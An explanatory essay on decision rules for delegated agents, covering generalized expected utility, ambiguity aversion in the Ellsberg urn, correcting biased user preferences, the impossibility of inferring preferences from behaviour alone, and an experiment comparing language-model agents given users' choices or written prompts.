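GEU = (Pl(X₁) ⊗ u₁) ⊕ (Pl(X₂) ⊗ u₂) ⊕ … ⊕ (Pl(Xₙ) ⊗ uₙ).

With probabilities, real-valued utilities and ordinary arithmetic, this is expected utility.

A booking agent could use the formula without any numbers. Suppose the user grades outcomes as terrible, poor, fine or terrific, and the designer defines ⊗ as follows:

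| | Terrible | Poor | Fine | Terrific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain or likely | Terrible | Poor | Fine | Terrific |
| Unlikely | Poor | Fine | Terrific | Terrific |
| Impossible | Terrific | Terrific | Terrific | Terrific |

An unlikely outcome counts as one grade better than it is, and an impossible one cannot lower an option's grade. Let ⊕ return the worse of two grades. These definitions meet all four requirements. The connecting itinerary is likely to give a terrific result (on time for €300) and unlikely to give a terrible one (late). The products are "terrific" and "poor", so the itinerary gets the worse grade, "poor". The direct flight is certain to be "fine", which is better than "poor", so the agent buys the direct flight.

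### Why the framework excludes nothing

Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation on acts has a GEU representation. The proof builds an expectation domain to order:

1. Each consequence is its own utility, so the utility of "late, €300 spent" is "late, €300 spent".
2. Each set of states is its own plausibility.
3. The operation ⊗ pairs every state in a set with a consequence.
4. The operation ⊕ pools the pairs.

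For the connecting itinerary, the formula then returns the pairs "first leg on time" with "on time, €300 spent" and "first leg late" with "late, €300 spent". These two pairs are the description of the act. Each act is therefore its own expected utility, and the designer can define ≲ by copying whatever ranking the person has. Even the cycle among the Basic, Plus and Flex fares can be represented this way.

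Maximizing generalized expected utility (GEU) does not by itself make an agent rational in any sense. Chu and Halpern see this generality as an advantage because they wanted a framework for studying decision rules, not another rule. But the rule in the proof amounts to a lookup table. With ten states and three consequences, there are 59,049 possible acts and about 1.7 billion pairs of acts, and the table can't rank a pair that nobody has entered.

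Monotonicity, the requirement that if x ≲ y then x ⊕ z ≲ y ⊕ z, makes ⊕ behave more like addition. Chu and Halpern show that this requirement alone still excludes no preferences, however strange. The relation ≲ has to compare complete acts, but it can leave parts of acts unranked, and monotonicity does not constrain unranked parts.

They also show that, for a given set of acts, a designer can fix the operations and the plausibility measure once and represent every possible preference relation by changing only the utility function. The construction attaches a copy of the whole preference relation to each utility. A component labelled "utility" may therefore contain much more than tastes, and a designer can't assume it will still make sense when the agent meets new options.

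The theorem assumes that an act is no more than the consequence it has in each state. In Chu and Halpern's example, Alice owns a red umbrella and a blue one, and the only consequences are getting wet and staying dry. Taking the red umbrella is then the same act as taking the blue one, so no GEU rule can prefer one to the other. If a user keeps preferring one of two options that look identical to the agent, the designer has probably left something out of the consequences.

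### Imposing postulates one at a time

Chu and Halpern match each of Savage's postulates P1 to P6 with a condition, A1 to A6, on the components of the decision rule. They prove that, under some background assumptions, the agent's ranking satisfies any subset of the postulates exactly when the components satisfy the matching conditions.

A1 has two parts. A1a requires that, of any two values the formula gives to available acts, one is at least as high as the other. A1b requires these comparisons to be transitive. Values that no available act receives can be incomparable or even form cycles, because the agent never has to choose between them.

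A2 corresponds to the sure-thing principle. Divide the states into an event and everything outside it. Let x₁ and x₂ be the values of two acts within the event, and let y₁ and y₂ be two values that the acts might share outside it. Then A2 requires that

x₁ ⊕ y₁ ≲ x₂ ⊕ y₁ exactly when x₁ ⊕ y₂ ≲ x₂ ⊕ y₂.

If two acts share a part, replacing it with a different shared part must not change how the acts rank. Ordinary addition has this property, because adding the same number to both sides of a comparison does not change their order.

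The rule with four grades violates A2, because an outcome shared by two options can determine whether the agent takes the price difference between them into account. Suppose two connecting itineraries cost €300 and €500 and have the same small risk of a late arrival, which the user calls terrible. If the first leg is on time, the cheap itinerary is terrific and the expensive one is fine. The rule grades both "poor" because the unlikely delay is the worst part of each, so the agent treats them as tied and may buy the expensive ticket. If the user instead called a late arrival fine, the rule would grade the cheap itinerary terrific and the expensive one fine, and the agent would buy the cheap one.

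A2 concerns parts of acts, so the value of a whole act has to equal the combined value of its parts. Chu and Halpern call a decision problem additive if, for any two non-empty sets of states X and Y with no state in common and any consequence c,

Pl(X or Y) ⊗ u(c) = (Pl(X) ⊗ u(c)) ⊕ (Pl(Y) ⊗ u(c)).

Probabilities satisfy this because, for example, 0.5u = 0.2u + 0.3u, but words such as "unlikely" and "likely" may not. Suppose a strike, a storm and a technical fault are each unlikely, but a delay from at least one of them is likely. A program that assessed the causes one at a time would grade a terrible delay "poor" three times and return "poor". A program that grouped them would return "terrible", so listing the causes separately would make the ticket look better.

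Conditions A3 to A6 translate postulates P3 to P6 into requirements on the components in the same way. The matches for P2, P3 and P6 assume additivity. Those for P2, P3, P4 and P6 also assume either that every act with finitely many consequences is available, or that acts with the same value are all available or all unavailable. The tickets on sale today will rarely meet either availability assumption. For P2, the sure-thing principle, the proof uses an availability assumption only to derive A2 from P2. A designer needs the converse, that A2 guarantees P2, and this holds in any additive problem whatever tickets are on sale.

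To build an agent that can lack a view about some pairs of options, the designer drops A1a and keeps A1b, the transitivity condition. Chu and Halpern name A1b as the condition to drop, but this appears to be a slip. If an agent instead ranks every act with finitely many consequences and satisfies all six conditions, then by Savage's theorem it will choose as if it maximized ordinary expected utility.

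A designer can use the conditions to test operations, but still has to find operations that satisfy them. Designers usually start by keeping ordinary arithmetic and changing only the beliefs or the final comparison, which is enough to handle unknown odds.

### Three rules for one urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone can win €100 by betting on the color of the next ball drawn. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", choosing the bet with known odds each time.

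These choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets is the first pair with €100 added to both bets if the ball is yellow. No single probability distribution fits these choices either. Preferring red to black means that black has a probability below one third. Yellow then has a probability above one third, so "red or yellow" is more likely to win than "black or yellow".

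An agent could represent the urn with two extreme distributions, one with no black balls and one with no yellow balls. In the order red, black, yellow, they are (1/3, 0, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3, 0). If utility is the number of euros, the four bets have these expected utilities:

| Winning color | No black balls | No yellow balls | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Black | 0 | 67 | 0 |
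| Red or yellow | 100 | 33 | 33 |
| Black or yellow | 67 | 67 | 67 |

Chu and Halpern describe two rules that an agent could apply to such pairs of numbers. Both use the same plausibility measure, which gives each event its pair of probabilities, and both multiply and add pairs entry by entry. They differ only in how they compare the results.

With the agreement rule, an act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good under both distributions. The agent can't rank red against black, because red is better by 33 under one distribution and worse by 33 under the other. Adding the yellow prize raises both bets by the same amount under each distribution, so the differences are still 33 and −33, and the agent can't rank the second pair either. The agent satisfies the sure-thing principle but violates completeness.

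Maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, ranks each bet by the lower of its two numbers. Red beats black by 33 to 0, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by 67 to 33, which matches the usual human choices. The agent can now compare any two bets, but it violates the sure-thing principle, because adding the yellow prize can change which distribution is worse.

The designer could also pick one distribution, such as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

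| Rule | Red against black | "Red or yellow" against "black or yellow" | Completeness | Sure-thing principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | No ranking | No ranking | Violates | Satisfies |
| Maxmin | Red | Black or yellow | Satisfies | Violates |
| Single distribution | Tie | Tie | Satisfies | Satisfies |

In the two rules that use a pair of distributions, the pair represents the agent's evidence about the urn, and the relation ≲ represents its attitude to missing evidence. A designer can therefore let a user change the attitude without changing the evidence.

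### Should a delegated agent avoid unknown odds?

The single distribution satisfies the most postulates, but nothing about the urn justifies choosing it. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that without information any choice of distribution is arbitrary, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. They describe rationality as a compromise between internal coherence and justification, much like the compromises people make in moral dilemmas. Justification matters for a delegated agent because it has to explain its decisions to someone. If it loses a user's money, the need to assume some probability is a weak explanation for having assumed one third.

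The case against caution rests on how a cautious agent responds to new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, including an aversion to information. Maxmin with the two distributions above shows how this aversion arises.

Suppose the user will already win €100 if the ball is yellow, and the agent can add the same prize for either red or black. The agent is then choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so it picks black. Now suppose someone offers to tell the agent, before it picks, whether the ball is yellow. If the agent learns that it isn't, it updates each distribution. In the urn with no black balls, the ball must be red. In the urn with no yellow balls, it is red with probability 1/3 and black with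 probability 2/3. Red is now worth at least 33 and black at least 0, so the agent picks red.

A sophisticated agent, which predicts its later choices, foresees this. If it accepted the information, it would end up with "red or yellow", worth 33 by its own rule, instead of "black or yellow", worth 67. It therefore refuses the information and would pay up to about €33 to avoid hearing it.

A naive agent does worse. Suppose it starts with a ticket for red and can change the ticket's color for €1 at any time. It pays €1 to switch to black before the draw, and if it then hears that the ball isn't yellow, it pays another €1 to switch back. Compared with doing nothing, it loses €1 if the ball is yellow and €2 if not.

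A resolute agent sticks to its plan to bet on black, but it has a different problem. An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), describes this as sensitivity to sunk costs. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent will bet on black if it paid for the yellow prize at the start and on red if it didn't. By then the yellow prize is worthless and the money is spent, so neither should affect the bet.

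Al-Najjar and Weinstein use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, in which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing an analysis of the decision. This test suits delegated agents well, because a user who reads in the log that the agent paid €30 to avoid information will want an explanation.

Siniscalchi's *Two out of Three Ain't Bad* replies that such behaviour results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally when the odds are unknown, and treats the refusal of free information as one of these trade-offs. In the urn example, the agent pays to avoid the news because hearing it first would stop it from committing to black. If it could hear the news and also commit itself to black, it would have no reason to refuse. This suggests a remedy for software, since a designer can supply the commitment. However, this makes the agent resolute, which brings back the dependence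 on sunk costs.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts much of the criticism but attributes the problems to aversion to unknown odds, not to the use of several distributions. The agreement rule doesn't have the updating problem. Before the news, the agent has no ranking of red and black. Afterwards, red is worth 100 and black 0 under one distribution, while red is worth 33 and black 67 under the other, so the agent still has no ranking. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expressly exclude this approach from their criticism.

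Nehring then asks what an agent should do when it can't rank its options, and why it shouldn't just pick one. His answer uses a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life is worth 0 if there is no god and −10 if there is one. Following a particular faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if there is none. With no evidence to separate the gods, someone might be attracted by the possible 9 and choose a faith at random. But with m faiths, if one of the gods exists, a random choice is worth

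9/m − 11(m − 1)/m = −11 + 20/m.

With more than 20 faiths, this is below −10. A random choice of faith is also worse than a secular life if there is no god, so it is worse whatever turns out to be true. Choosing one faith makes sense only if its god has a probability of at least 5%, and more than 20 rival gods can't all be that probable.

An agent choosing among 30 obscure investments with similar payoffs could make the same mistake. It could defend each one by pointing to some distribution in its set, but the evidence would support all 30 defences equally, and they can't all be right. Nehring recommends choosing options that can still be justified under this kind of scrutiny, which he calls robust choice. He accepts that robust choice depends on the whole list of options and violates the usual consistency conditions. This is a serious drawback for an agent that shops online, because a website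 can add or remove options to influence what the agent buys.

Maxmin also has a practical weakness, because it values each option only by the most pessimistic distribution in the set. Suppose a traveller values a direct flight at 0.7, arriving on time for €300 with a connection at 1, and arriving late at 0. At a new airport with few records, the chance of a late first leg might be anywhere from 5% to 40%. The connecting itinerary is then worth between 0.95 and 0.6, so a maxmin agent buys the direct flight. If the designer adds a model that puts the chance of a delay at 90%, the lowest value falls to 0.1, and the agent would choose any direct flight worth more than that. The designer therefore has to justify which distributions to include, and this choice can be as arbitrary as picking a single distribution.

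Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet may know or control the odds, so it is sensible to be suspicious, and people may carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. A delegated agent should be suspicious of a stranger who offers a bet on black, because the stranger may have filled the urn, but it has no such reason to be suspicious of the weather. An expected-utility agent can handle the stranger without maxmin by treating the offer itself as evidence about the odds.

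On balance, a delegated agent that makes many decisions or plans in stages should act on a single distribution and update it as information arrives. It can still keep a set of distributions to find out when its choice depends on a guess. In the airport example, the connecting itinerary is better only if the chance of a delay is below 30%. The range from 5% to 40% includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the agent has a reason to look for better records or ask the user. If the same itinerary were better under every distribution in the set, the agent could book it without asking.

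Maxmin is easier to defend when the agent makes a single irreversible decision and no further information will arrive, because the agent then has no later choice that could conflict with the first. The case for it is stronger if the user wants protection against the worst plausible odds.

### When one rule can represent another

A GEU representation of one user's preferences covers only that user's current decision problem. A designer who wants a program for a whole class of users needs to represent the rule itself, whatever beliefs and tastes go into it. In *Great Expectations. Part II*, Chu and Halpern say that one rule represents another if some translation turns every input of the second rule into an input of the first that has the same situation, tastes and beliefs and produces the same ranking. For GEU, the translation may choose the two operations and the way of comparing valuations,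 but it must not change the user's stated utilities and plausibilities.

Maxmin expected utility passes. Its translation lists an act's expected utility under each distribution and compares acts by the lowest entries in their lists, as in the urn example. A rule that ranks acts by their worst possible consequence also passes. In its translation, ⊕ returns the lower of two values and ⊗ discards impossible outcomes.

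Minimax regret, which picks the act whose largest regret is smallest, takes more work to translate. An act's regret in a state is the gap between its utility and the best utility available in that state. Suppose the connecting itinerary has utility 1 if the first leg is on time and 0 if it is late, while the direct flight has utility 0.9 either way. The largest regret is then 0.9 for the connection and 0.1 for the direct flight. Because this rule doesn't use beliefs, the translation can use an invented plausibility measure. Chu and Halpern's measure gives a late first leg a plausibility of e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. If the direct flight sells out, that plausibility falls to e^(−1), or about 0.37, although the chance of a delay hasn't changed. The number makes the formula work but doesn't measure how likely a delay is, so a programmer shouldn't report it to users as a belief.

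Choquet expected utility is the interesting failure. It replaces probabilities with a function ν that gives each set of states a number from 0 to 1 and never gives a larger set a smaller number. The numbers for separate events need not add up. With utilities in order from worst to best,

CEU = u₁ + ν(at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + ν(at least uₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Buchak's risk-weighted formula has this form, with r applied to a probability in place of ν.

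Chu and Halpern's counterexample has three states, and it may help to think of a delayed parcel. The courier guarantees that it will come in the morning or the afternoon, not the evening, and gives no other information. An agent could set ν to 1 for any set that includes both morning and afternoon, and to 0 for every other set. It has two plans:

| Plan | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
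| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Plan B is certain to give at least 2, while plan A may give only 1. Under Choquet expected utility, this difference makes plan A worth 1 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 and plan B worth 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2.

GEU gives both plans the same value, whatever ⊗ and ⊕ are. Its formula uses only the plausibility of getting exactly 1, exactly 2 and exactly 3. Each of these outcomes occurs at just one time of day, and ν assigns 0 to each individual time of day, so the formula has the same inputs for both plans.

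In general, a rule has a GEU representation exactly when it meets two conditions. It must rank constant-utility acts by their utility, and it must treat acts alike when the user's stated tastes and beliefs don't distinguish them. Choquet expected utility violates the second condition with the two plans.

Chu and Halpern get around this with an ordinal representation, which keeps the order of the utilities and plausibilities but may change their values. The translation can then label each plausibility with the set of states it came from, and each utility with its consequence. The formula can use these labels to recover the whole act, as in the lookup table. A rule has an ordinal representation as long as it ranks consequences that are certain to occur by their utilities. Almost every rule does this, including Choquet expected utility.

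For the parcel, a designer can more simply replace the courier's guarantee with the equivalent set of all distributions that give the evening a probability of zero. Maxmin over that set values plan A at 1 and plan B at 2, as Choquet expected utility does. Chu and Halpern note that this works whenever ν is a belief function, a type of measure that assigns each event the lowest probability it has in some set of distributions. The agent then has a proper GEU rule, but its beliefs are stated differently and in more detail.

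### What the designer still has to supply

Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function because it fixes the arithmetic in advance. GEU doesn't, so even an agent that satisfies all of Savage's postulates has no unique representation. The lookup table and ordinary expected utility can produce the same choices, so an auditor who sees only the choices can't tell which one the agent uses or how it would respond to new data. The theorems concern a ranking at one moment, so the designer has to add a rule for revising plausibilities when new data arrives.

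The theorems also don't cover how much computing a rule requires. A probability distribution over 20 states needs 20 numbers, but a general plausibility measure needs a value for every set of states, which makes 1,048,576 values. Chu and Halpern observe that a GEU rule is compact only if the operations and the comparison have short descriptions, which natural choices usually do. Maxmin over a short list of distributions is practical because it takes one expected utility for each distribution. The grades in the booking example take even less computation.

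Finally, the method takes the user's tastes and beliefs as given. It accepts the ratings "terrific" and "terrible", but it has no procedure for determining which outcomes should get these ratings, or for handling a user who calls the same late arrival terrible one day and fine the next.

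## Learning the preferences of users who contradict themselves

An agent that maximizes expected utility needs a utility for every outcome, and it usually has to infer these from its user's answers. Suppose a user says that €40 for certain is as good as a 50% chance of €100 and otherwise nothing. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, expected utility gives u(40) = 0.50. But if this user underweights a 50% chance, as most people do, the answer partly reflects that underweighting, and 0.50 overstates the utility of €40.

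### Three agents built from one answer

A designer can use the answer in three ways. A literal agent takes it at face value and uses the expected utility model that fits it best. A copying agent uses a model of human bias, such as prospect theory, and chooses as the model predicts the user would. A corrected agent starts from the same model but removes the bias before choosing.

The usual weighting function from prospect theory gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, so the user's indifference means that u(40) is 0.42. The copying agent evaluates new offers using this utility and the weights, while the corrected agent uses the same utility with the stated probabilities.

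| Offer | Literal agent | Copying agent | Corrected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 for certain, or a 45% chance of €100 | 0.50 against 0.45: takes the €40 | 0.42 against 0.40: takes the €40 | 0.42 against 0.45: gambles on €100 |
| A 22% chance of €40, or a 10% chance of €100 | 0.110 against 0.100: tries for €40 | 0.115 against 0.186: tries for €100 | 0.093 against 0.100: tries for €100 |

If the model is right, the copying agent makes the same choices as the user. The corrected agent differs from the user in the first row, and the literal agent does in the second. Taking the user's answer at face value is therefore not neutral, because it builds the user's reaction to a 50% chance into a utility that the agent then applies at every other probability.

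The result in the first row is close, so it depends on how strongly this user weights probabilities. The usual γ of 0.61 is a median across people. If the user's own γ were above 0.68, the corrected utility would be above 0.45 and the corrected agent would take the €40 as well. A designer who applies the median to everyone will correct some users too much and others too little.

### When two questions give two utilities

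The agent could also have asked what chance of €100 would be as good as €40 for certain. Under expected utility, the user should answer 50%, since the indifference is the same. But people's answers to this kind of question imply higher utilities. With typical prospect-theory parameters, a user whose u(40) is 0.42 would answer about 70%.

The explanation in Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, combines probability weighting with loss aversion. When the €40 is fixed and the probability varies, people tend to treat the €40 as already theirs. Winning €100 then feels like a gain, and getting nothing feels like a loss. At the point of indifference the two balance:

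w⁺(p) × (1 − u(40)) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(40).

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses, and λ is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Solving for the utility gives

u(40) = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

If the user answers 70% to the second question, the usual parameters give w⁺ = 0.534, w⁻ = 0.328 and λ = 2.25, so u(40) is 0.42, the same as from the first question. Taken literally, the first answer gives 0.50 and the second gives 0.70. The nearest single value is their average, 0.60. An agent that used it would choose €40 over a 55% chance of €100, but the user, who was indifferent at 50%, would take the gamble.

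In Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between answers to the two kinds of question. They still recommend using corrected utilities only when it isn't possible to resolve the inconsistencies by talking to the person again. A booking agent usually can talk to the user again, so it should normally tell the user about the two answers before it corrects anything.

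Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, had 65 economics students value health states by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. Prospect theory fitted the answers better than expected utility when one of the two options was certain, but no better when both were risky. This suggests that an agent could measure utility without correcting for bias by asking users to compare only risky options. For example, it could ask what chance of €100 is as good as a 35% chance of €40. The user's answer divided by 0.35 would be u(40).

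The shortcut may not work for every user. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect it worked because their students overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do. A user with the usual weights and a u(40) of 0.42 would answer about 6%, and dividing that by 0.35 gives 0.17.

Designers can also measure each person's biases and correct for them, instead of assuming typical ones. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) did this for two standard ways of valuing ill health. The first is to ask people what risk of death they would accept for a cure, and the second is to ask how many years of life they would give up for one. The two methods gave significantly different values for the same health states, but the differences disappeared after correction. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) applied a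 similar approach in online interviews with 150 members of the public. Individual correction is therefore feasible outside a student laboratory, but users have to answer extra questions that serve only to measure their biases.

All these corrections depend on a guess about what the user treats as the starting point. The 0.42 from the first question assumes that the user compared both options with getting nothing, as the 2001 data suggest. If the user thought of the €100 as the starting point and anything less as a loss, the formula becomes u(40) = 1 − w⁻(0.5) = 0.55. The corrected agent would then take €40 over the 45% chance of €100. The user's answer is the same in both cases, so the agent can't use it to choose the right correction.

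### Is there a consistent preference to recover?

The corrected agent overrides its user on the grounds that €40 is really worth 0.42 to them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this approach, which they call preference purification. It treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without them. In their view, this assumes that each person contains an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which a psychological shell distorts. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent.

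One of their examples is a 1990 experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Students choosing between a mug and money had a median valuation of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back had a median of $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the gap looks irrational, but that does not establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The Allais choices described earlier raise the same difficulty, because expected utility theory rules out the usual pair of answers without indicating which one to change.

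Defining the right answer as whatever the person would choose with perfect reasoning might not remove the inconsistency. Infante and colleagues test this definition with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but this knowledge may not determine which is better for him overall. He still feels Joe's inclination towards the item at the front, and Infante and colleagues argue that he would break no principle of good reasoning by following it.

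This is a particular problem for Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's method. Infante and colleagues illustrate its intended use with a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, and the answers don't fit expected utility. The physician fits prospect theory to them, sets the probability weights and loss aversion to neutral values, and uses the result to choose the treatment. If the patient never had preferences that fit expected utility, the physician is following preferences the patient never held.

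Hausman (2016) replies to critics of purified preferences in *On the Econ within*. He questions the claims that these preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them, as well as the view that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying their purified preferences. He discusses a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each one. It seems safe to say that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational, and we can say so without finding a separate rational agent inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticized.

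Another reply defines purified preferences as the ones a person would have if their preferences satisfied certain postulates, whatever mental process produced them. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but many consistent sets of preferences may be equally close to what the person said. For the mug, a consistent valuation could be $3.12, $7.12 or anything between.

The 2001 and 2019 experiments provide some evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that people have no stable tastes under their biases. Answers to different kinds of question agreed after correction, which there would be little reason to expect if people had no such tastes. This agreement supports the model as a description of how people answer, but it does not show that they would want an agent to discard the behaviour that the model labels as bias.

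Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, it is reasonable to assume that a customer who picks a more expensive tariff wanted the cheaper one. A delegated agent can correct errors like this without asking. In the €40 case, a designer should instead present the correction as a policy that the user can accept or refuse, such as "I will treat a 45% chance as 45%, even when you would find the sure amount more comfortable". The user can agree to this without believing that they valued €40 at 0.42 all along.

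The same difficulty applies to the copying agent. It needs no inner preference, but someone still has to decide whether it should copy the person who would pay $3.12 for the mug or the one who wouldn't sell it for less than $7.12.

### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent cannot work out by observation alone which of its user's choices were mistakes, even if it knows what the user would do in every possible situation.

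"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as two parts. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. If the observed behaviour is π, any pair with p(R) = π explains it perfectly. Such a planner exists for every R, because a planner could ignore R and do what the person does. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

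This matters because the explanations recommend different actions. Take the user who prefers €40 to a 45% chance of €100:

| Explanation | What the user wants | How the user decides | What an agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | Money, with u(40) = 0.50 | Maximizes expected utility | Take the €40 |
| Weighting is an error | Money, with u(40) = 0.42 | Underweights the 45% chance | Gamble |
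| Everything is an error | To have as little money as possible | Always picks the option that is worst for them | Give the money away |
| No preferences | Nothing | Acts from habit | Anything |

The third explanation is absurd, but it fits the behaviour as well as the others do. If (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does the pair with both parts reversed, because a person who wanted the opposite and always acted against their own interests would do exactly the same things.

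Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the evidence, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a short instruction, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the user wants nothing or that the user wants exactly whatever they do.

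They also argue that a sensible account of human bias is likely to be more complex than these, because it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate and for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they state it as a conjecture. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But the reversed explanation stays about as short as the original in any language that can express a double negation briefly, so simplicity still can't rule out the reversed explanation, which is the worst mistake.

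Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Observing the user's behaviour can't remove this risk, because it doesn't rule out any reward function.

### Assumptions that would separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's wants or reasoning that designers can't learn from observation. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about which of their friends' decisions were mistakes. Designers can use several such assumptions.

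The weakest assumption is that everybody prefers more money to less, other things being equal. This rules out the reversed explanation and the one in which the user wants nothing. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, whose approach Infante and colleagues describe, go further. They infer a person's beliefs from the bets the person accepts, assuming that the person wants more money and better odds of getting it. They count any difference between those beliefs and the known frequencies as a mistake. This works for a traveller who wrongly thinks a connection is reliable, but it can't settle the €40 case if the user knows that the chance is 45% and still prefers the sure amount.

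The most common assumption in machine learning is that people choose well but with random noise. In the version Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to e^(β × EU(c)), where β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. Since β can't be negative, the model excludes people who reliably act against their own interests. It also can't represent systematic bias. Suppose the user takes €40 over the 45% chance nine times out of ten. With β = 20, the model's estimate of u(40) is about 0.56, and more observations at that rate will only make the estimate more certain.

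The designer can instead list known biases, such as those in prospect theory, and fit them along with the preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a list may omit something important. Alternatively, the agent can learn the biases from data, starting from the assumption that people are close to noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first step, but the assumption is still normative because it determines which of the equally good explanations the agent will find.

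Even if prospect theory fit the user's choices perfectly, the designer would still have to decide, or let the user decide, whether the user's probability weights are errors to remove or attitudes to respect.

Asking the user helps, but the answer is also behaviour, and it may depend on which arguments the user has heard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which answers to the Allais problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A designer should therefore show the user the arguments for both sides before recording that the user wants their choices corrected, and let the user change that preference later.

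A more cautious approach is to use only choices that don't depend on presentation. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest respecting a person's preference between two options if it stays the same however the options are presented, and otherwise accepting that the ranking is unclear. Infante and colleagues call the basic version of this criterion rather unhelpful because it leaves so much undecided. That criticism is fair for a guide to public policy, but a delegated agent can ask the user about the undecided cases. It could book without asking when the literal, copying and corrected models all lead to the same ticket, and ask otherwise.

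### Choices or written instructions

Most people who use a language model as a delegate will write instructions rather than answer questions about gambles. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which works better. Their analysis covers 267 US adults, after they excluded six who wrote uninformative instructions and 23 who pasted text into their instructions.

The experiment had these steps:

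1. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for the common ratio effect and the related common consequence effect, which is the pattern in Allais's problem.
2. They wrote a prompt describing how an AI agent should choose for them. They could look back at their choices and had to spend at least a minute on it.
3. They decided whether an agent should receive their choices or their prompt.
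4. They made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that these would serve to test the agents.

People had a reason to take each step seriously because one decision, made either by them or by an agent on their behalf, determined a bonus. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. One agent received a person's 13 choices, another received the person's prompt, and each predicted the 13 new choices. The match rate is the share of new choices an agent predicted correctly.

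| Source of the predictions | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Claude with no information about the person | 65% |
| Claude with the person's prompt | 71% |
| Claude with a prompt that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| Claude with the person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Expected utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is statistically significant and appeared for easy, hard and Allais-type questions. Two choices from the hard or Allais-type questions were enough to match a written prompt, but two from the easy questions were not. An agent that knew nothing about the person already got 65% right, so the choices added nine points and the prompts six.

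The prompts seem to have done worse because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the prompts from people's choices, the result was not significantly different from using the choices directly. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own, and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. The gap between the two agents tended to be smaller when a person's prompt was closer in meaning to Claude's. This suggests a useful design in which the agent drafts a description of the user's preferences from a few choices and the user edits it. The user can then see what the agent has inferred, which a list of past choices doesn't show.

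Results differed greatly between people, which the averages don't show. The agent given the choices did better for 46% of them, the agent given the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

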